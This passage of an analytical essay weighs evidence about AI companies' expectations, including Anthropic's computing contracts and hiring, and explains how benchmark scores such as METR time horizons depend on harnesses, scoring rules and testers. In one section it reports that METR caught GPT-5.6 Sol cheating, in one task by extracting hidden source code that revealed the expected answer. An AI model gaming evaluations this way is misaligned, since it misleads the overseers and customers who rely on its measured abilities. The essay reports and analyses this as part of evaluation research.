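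Companies would buy much the same environments, at least for now, whether or not they expected this training to generalize, so the purchases can't show whether it will. They do show that models in 2025 needed a lot of special practice to do ordinary office tasks well. Patel's argument is strong as a description of those models, but much weaker as evidence of what the companies' leaders expected by 2028.

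### How much sales hiring proves

A likelihood ratio puts a number on how weak such evidence is. All the numbers here are illustrative. The hypothesis is that a company's leaders expect to automate most office work within two years, and an outsider gives it a 30 percent chance. The outsider thinks that sales hiring would rise in 70 percent of companies with such leaders and 90 percent of the others:

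likelihood ratio = 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78

chance after seeing the hiring = (0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.21 / 0.84 = 25 percent

The hiring should lower the outsider's estimate only from 30 percent to 25, because most companies with fast-growing revenue hire salespeople, whatever their leaders think about the future of office work.

The hiring is much more damning only if leaders with these expectations would rarely hire more salespeople. If only 30 percent of such companies would do so, the result falls to 12.5 percent, and at 9 percent it falls to about 4 percent. A critic who relies on this argument has to defend a number that low, which is difficult because salespeople quickly earn back their pay.

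### What Anthropic has committed to buy

Anthropic has committed much more money to computing contracts than to payroll, and for much longer, so the contracts should be better evidence of what its leaders expect. But published totals for these contracts range from $417 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they include different things.

| Amount | Source of the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
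| $417 billion | S-1 of 26 October 2026 | Agreements with computing suppliers |
| About $800 billion | Journalists' sums from the same filing | Firm contracts plus spending that is cancellable or only possible |
| $895.4 billion | Amended filing of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Amended filing of 10 November | The same |

The first two figures come from news reports. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* gives the $417 billion figure and adds $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that MarketWatch's $807 billion, one of the larger estimates, mixed contracts with very different terms.

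The amended filing is the best basis for estimating how much of the spending is firm. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or getting permits. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76 percent. The share was similar in an earlier draft of the prospectus. About 80 percent of the $518 billion in that draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

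Anthropic's formal table of contractual obligations gives a stricter count of only $320.0 billion, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The rest of the larger total probably includes leases on equipment that hasn't arrived yet and contracts signed after September. Every total leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments, which have no fixed amount.

The terms differ a lot between suppliers.

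| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion from November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom | About $161 billion of equipment leases | Only after a default |
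| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion to 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to about $44.6 billion to 2033 | It can drop any of four batches that arrives too late |

Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay the minimum in its Amazon contract whether or not it uses the capacity. If it used only $80 billion of computing by April 2036, it would still owe the other $30 billion. Its contract with Nscale, a data-centre builder, is much less certain. Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi* reports that in mid-November Nscale had no binding commitments for the financing the deal requires.

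### Belief in demand

The payment dates suggest that the amounts could make sense even to someone who doesn't expect AI to transform the economy. Infobae reports that about $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and a total of about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $377.7 billion for the three and a quarter years from October 2027, or about $116 billion a year.

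In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio while paying $116 billion a year for computing, it would need revenue to average about $212 billion a year, 3.1 times its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue growth of about 50 percent a year would be enough, and revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter alone.

That growth may not happen. The calculation also gives only a minimum, because Anthropic will surely sign more contracts. But $212 billion is less than 0.2 percent of the world's yearly output, so the company's leaders could sign these contracts without expecting AI to do most office work.

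Anthropic has already underestimated demand once. In December 2025, Amodei described the company's future computing needs as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that "it's hard to avoid making a mistake", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Anthropic was then running short of computing. It attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It paid those prices in the last quarter before it sold shares to the public, when a profit would have been especially welcome, which is good evidence that computing was limiting its business.

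Salespeople can be useful to Anthropic even while it lacks the capacity to serve all its customers. They can steer scarce capacity towards customers who pay more. They can also find buyers for capacity that is due later, most of which Anthropic will have to pay for whether or not anyone wants it.

### Other people's money

A large contract is weaker evidence that a company believes its own forecasts if someone else will bear much of the loss. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one example, a $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys chips designed by Google and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the equipment,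 covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build five data centres, with Google supporting the rent.

Borrowing can greatly reduce the chance of success that owners need before a project is worth the risk to them. Suppose a project costs $100 and brings in $200 if AI does well and $20 if it does badly. Someone paying the full cost needs about a 44 percent chance of success to break even on average. Now suppose the owners put in $10 and borrow $90, and the lenders can claim only what the project earns. Ignoring interest, the owners gain $100 or lose $10, so they break even on average with about a 9 percent chance of success. These numbers are illustrative, but owners in this position can reasonably commit to a project they think will probably fail.

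Lenders and suppliers protect themselves in case an AI company's revenue falls short. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes notes worth up to $42 billion that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom to cover lease payments. The notes carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15 percent discount. The penalties Anthropic accepted are better evidence than the size of the contract that it expects revenue to grow.

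The lenders' conduct is useful evidence too, because they earn a fixed rate and gain nothing extra if AI transforms the economy. Epoch AI reports that investors lent $4.5 billion of the chip money without Broadcom's support at 8.5 percent, while most of the supported debt pays 5.75 percent. If the lenders expected to lose half their money in a default, the extra 2.75 points would cover about a one-in-eighteen chance of default each year. So they thought demand would probably be strong enough for Anthropic to keep paying for five years.

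Suppliers have more mixed motives. Broadcom and Google sell more chips if Anthropic builds more, and Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. A supplier may also accept a risky customer to take business from a rival.

### Belief in capability

How Anthropic divides its existing computing is better evidence of its belief in future capability than how much it has ordered. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the S-1 that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use of Claude.

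Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue to work on future models. It says that customers want more computing than it can supply, and it treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could presumably have moved some chips from research to paying customers. It earned $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving them, though the extra sales would probably have earned less per dollar than the average, and some chips may suit training better. The share of computing that served customers fell from at most 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 percent a year later, while revenue grew 14-fold.

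This suggests that the leaders expect better models to be very valuable, as the S-1's statements about self-improving AI also imply. But they could have made the same choice while expecting only ordinary progress, because customers would leave for OpenAI or Google if Claude fell behind.

The same calculation can be applied to spending, again with illustrative numbers. Suppose leaders who expect to automate most office work within two years would sign contracts on this scale 90 percent of the time, and other leaders of an equally fast-growing company would do so 60 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises an outsider's estimate that the leaders expect this from 30 percent to 39 percent. If the sales hiring counted as separate evidence, the two together would put the estimate at 33 percent, close to the original 30.

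The contracts and the sales hiring aren't separate evidence, however. A company that must pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, used or not, has to find customers for it, whatever its leaders expect of AI. Once an outsider knows about the contracts, the sales hiring is about equally likely whatever the leaders expect, so the estimate should stay near 39 percent.

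## What test scores show, and who ran the test

A company's hiring and contracts show little about what its models can do. Test scores measure this more directly, and outsiders can compare them across companies and years. But a score also depends on the tasks, the scoring rule, the software around the model and the people who ran the test. Changing one of these can move a score as much as a year of progress.

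### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. They collected 170 tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Picking out a certain type of file takes about 3 seconds, for example, and rewriting a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs much faster takes about 8 hours. They paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, averaged the times of those who succeeded, and ran each model about eight times on every task. Then they fitted a curve to each model's results:

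p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50 percent.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at roughly 16 hours for a 50 percent success rate and 3 hours for 80 percent. These two estimates are enough to draw the whole curve of success rate against task length. The formula makes the odds of success (h/t)^β, where h is the 50 percent horizon and t is the task length. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (16/3)^β = 4 and β is about 0.83.

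| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 32% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 13% |

An employer who needed 99 percent reliability could trust the model only with tasks of up to about 4 minutes, if the curve holds at that level. Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure even a 95 percent horizon with confidence.

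A model's 80 percent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. METR found that these horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 percent horizons, but the gap can be much wider. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50 percent and 63 minutes at 80 percent, a 14-fold gap. A wider gap means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and at the rate these estimates imply, the model would still fail about one in ten 15-minute tasks.

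METR later estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR's David Rein warned people to take the noise in this estimate seriously, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The ends of the interval are about 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take people. The model also solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

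The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that doubles every model's measured horizon doesn't change the doubling time.

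The same multiple of the horizon can reflect different gains in ability, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Small changes in measured ability also move horizons in that range a long way. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 9 minutes to 4.

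The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If that ratio held for other work, a 16-hour horizon would equal 53 minutes to 3.2 hours of an experienced employee's time. The experiment was small, but it is a good reason not to read the times on the chart as those of an expert colleague.

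Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and used tasks that a computer can score, that involve no other people, and in which mistakes are rarely penalized. Kwa and colleagues did find that models do worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But performance on both had improved at a similar rate, which is hard to explain if the chart measures nothing of substance.

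### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the formula behind Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores:

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the ability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates the abilities and difficulties together from published scores, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

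Only the difference between C and D matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, a model at 165 is about a year ahead of one at 150, but it isn't "10 percent better". The next table shows how a 15-point gain would change scores on three benchmarks, with α set at 0.1 for illustration.

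| Benchmark difficulty | Score of a model at 150 | Score of a model at 165 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 97% | 9 points |
| 150 | 50% | 82% | 32 points |
| 170 | 12% | 38% | 26 points |

The same progress can look like a breakthrough on one test and a slowdown on another. A jump on a single benchmark may therefore occur mainly because the benchmark's difficulty was close to the model's ability, and the index corrects for this.

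*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a single number for simplicity, but acknowledges that one number can't really capture a model's abilities. The ranking still seems fairly sound. *Messier* (2026), which collects results from many agent benchmarks, fitted a similar statistical model to its own data and ranked 74 AI models in nearly the same order as Epoch AI, with a correlation of 0.84. Agreement on the order doesn't confirm the size of the gaps between models, and both rankings would share any fault common to benchmarks in general.

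Each score also has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that interval equals about five and a half months of progress, so a lead of one or two points shows very little.

### One model, several scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7 percent with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a system has to work out the rules for itself, and a harness is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and retries during a test. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the higher score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers can't use, and the lower one from the benchmark's neutral harness.

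The neutral harness's score of 62.7 percent is the right one for ranking Astra against other companies' models. The higher score, from OpenAI's harness, is closer to Astra's capability, which includes what it can do with suitable tools. Critics who call 62.7 percent the "true" score mistake a fair comparison for a limit on the model. But OpenAI's harness might suit these puzzles unusually well, so a customer shouldn't expect a similar gain on other work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that solving its closed puzzles doesn't prove a system is AGI.

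Estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied even more. METR (2026) tested the model in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust.

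If a model makes ten attempts at a task and succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four, its success rate is 40 percent when cheating counts as failure, 67 percent when the tester discards those attempts, and 80 percent when cheating counts as success. A change from 40 to 80 percent across all tasks would change the horizon by a factor of almost nine on the Mythos Preview curve. Sol's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. The lowest figure is the safest for judging useful work, but it may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut.

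A model's result also changes when it can't reason in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a set of tasks that Astra had almost completely solved. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so they too had underestimated progress.

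OpenAI reported 72.6 percent for Astra and 65.7 percent for Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs. Scores on that test that include partial credit can't be compared with the share of tasks a model finishes. If one model does seven of the ten steps in every task, and another finishes seven tasks in ten but makes no progress on the rest, both score 70 percent with partial credit. If only finished tasks count, the first scores zero and the second still scores 70 percent. A customer who needs a completed tax return would much prefer the second model.

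The choice of tests can decide which model leads. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index twice in one week of September 2026. The revisions removed a science test on which scores had reached the ceiling, added tests of terminal work and office automation, and made more questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

| Version of the index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
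|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2, four days later | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

Fable's five-point lead disappeared even though neither model had changed. Fable was stronger at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra at terminal work and automation, so which model ranks higher depends on how much weight each kind of work gets.

### Company scores against independent scores

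The best-known gap between a company's test score and an independent one involves OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the FrontierMath problems. When Epoch AI tested the version released the following April, it scored about 10 percent. OpenAI had used more computing power per problem, the set of problems had changed, and the released model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested in December, so the company probably hadn't invented its figure. But anyone who expected the released model to match the announcement overestimated its score by a factor of about two and a half.

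OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also needs careful reading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the measure gives partial credit and that the two models ran at different effort settings, with Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over.

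Those nine tasks could considerably change the size of Astra's lead. If Fable averaged 50 percent on the other 113 (an illustrative figure), its score on the full set could be anywhere from 46.3 to 53.7 percent, which would put Astra ahead by between 1.8 and 9.2 points. The claim about cost depends on the effort setting. Mowshowitz reports that Fable led Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting, but that the leading models were all tied at 62 at the next setting down. A buyer who used the lower setting could avoid much of the expense in OpenAI's comparison while giving up a little performance.

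An independent result can be higher than the company's own. In its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and published a figure of 1.9 on 5 November. METR used Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index but included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

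In September, by contrast, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data don't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

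METR lists several reasons why 1.9 may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR thinks the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and it cut most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Other METR evaluations also depend on the AI developer's cooperation. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about Sol. METR had ten business days of access for its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026), and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, METR takes free computing credits from AI companies but no money.

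These arrangements give companies some influence over what METR publishes, but METR has still published unwelcome findings, including a post, approved by OpenAI, that reported a record rate of cheating. The larger danger is probably omission, since readers can't tell which conclusion the removed evidence supports. An outside test is most convincing when the tester controls what it publishes, and few tests of unreleased models meet that condition.

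### Faulty tests

An honest tester can still get a misleading score from a faulty test. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, each with automatic tests that check whether a model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. If those tests rejected every correct repair except the original programmer's, a perfect engineer who had never seen the answers would score about 84 percent. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9 percent, so the benchmark had little room to measure real improvement. A score well above 84 percent could suggest that a model had memorized solutions, and the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI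 has also found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which coding tests people trust. Its findings are still fairly credible, because anyone can read the problems and check whether a test requires something missing from the instructions.

The tests can also be too lenient. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor code quality and broken conventions. If that share held for a model that scored 80 percent, maintainers would accept its work on only about 40 percent of the problems. The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because the tests reject some correct solutions and pass some code that maintainers wouldn't accept.

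### How much of its own research AI does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

A constant tendency to overestimate Claude's role can't explain the increase, though the model that rated the work may well have such a tendency. If it had wrongly rated a fixed 13 percent of human-led work as led by Claude, February's figure would have been at least 13 percent, and it was below 1. The increase could still be partly false if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if staff began to write instructions that made Claude appear to lead more of the work. People could test for this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

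Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But two data points fit very different forecasts. If the share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it reaches 51 percent in February 2027, but if the odds keep multiplying at the same rate, as on a logistic curve, it reaches 92 percent. Neither calculation shows whether the last part of the work is harder to automate than the first.

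In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, and it did about as well.

The study is fairly good evidence that those agents could not reliably do research alone, though two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. If authors would accept 80 percent of such results, both would be rejected only 4 percent of the time, but if they would accept half, both would be rejected a quarter of the time. The study doesn't contradict Anthropic's index, which counts work that people supervise and that often begins with a question a person chose.

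METR's newest results also suggest that models are weaker at judgment. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Judgment is harder to train than coding because no computer can quickly check whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

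METR also measures AI capability in money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement, and the AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models could each spend up to $10,000 improving a version that volunteers had already refined 78 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

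At that human rate, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4 percent. These models were therefore useful for small improvements but poor substitutes for a researcher with a larger budget. They were older than Astra and Mythos 5, and the human cost is very uncertain, so the figures are probably more useful as an example of how to measure research ability than as an estimate of its current level.

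AI with weak judgment can still greatly speed up a company's research if people supply the judgment. METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from using AI, mostly as an assistant. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate.

### From scores to useful work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the real tasks AI completes are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal work, the length of tasks AI could complete at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks are skewed toward tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to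 score them.

Naam's data come from tasks that nobody designed to be easy to grade, which is an advantage. But staff choose which tasks to give an agent, and they tend to choose harder ones as agents improve. If researchers used to hand over routine two-hour jobs and now hand over confusing ones, the measured horizon could stay flat while the model gets much better. The internal figures also depend on estimates of how long a person would have taken, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks. Naam's comparison is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon overstates what an employee can delegate today, but weaker evidence that progress has slowed.

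Measuring how much AI helps requires a comparison with the same kind of work done without it, and a randomized trial makes that comparison fair. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

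The slowdown is weak evidence of how the much better tools of late 2026 affect programmers' speed. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is more likely to have lasted, because people who work with AI still don't see how long the same job would have taken without it. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

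The trial would be hard to repeat now. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure. An engineer might need two hours for a task by hand and three with an agent, but could run four agents at once and finish four tasks in three hours instead of eight. Each task would take 50 percent longer, but output per hour would be 2.7 times as high. A trial could avoid this problem by assigning whole weeks with or without AI and comparing what people finish, though companies may be unwilling to give up AI for weeks at a time. METR is also considering automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. That would be cheaper and would cover current tools, but it would require an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, which the programmers in the 2025 trial got badly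 wrong.
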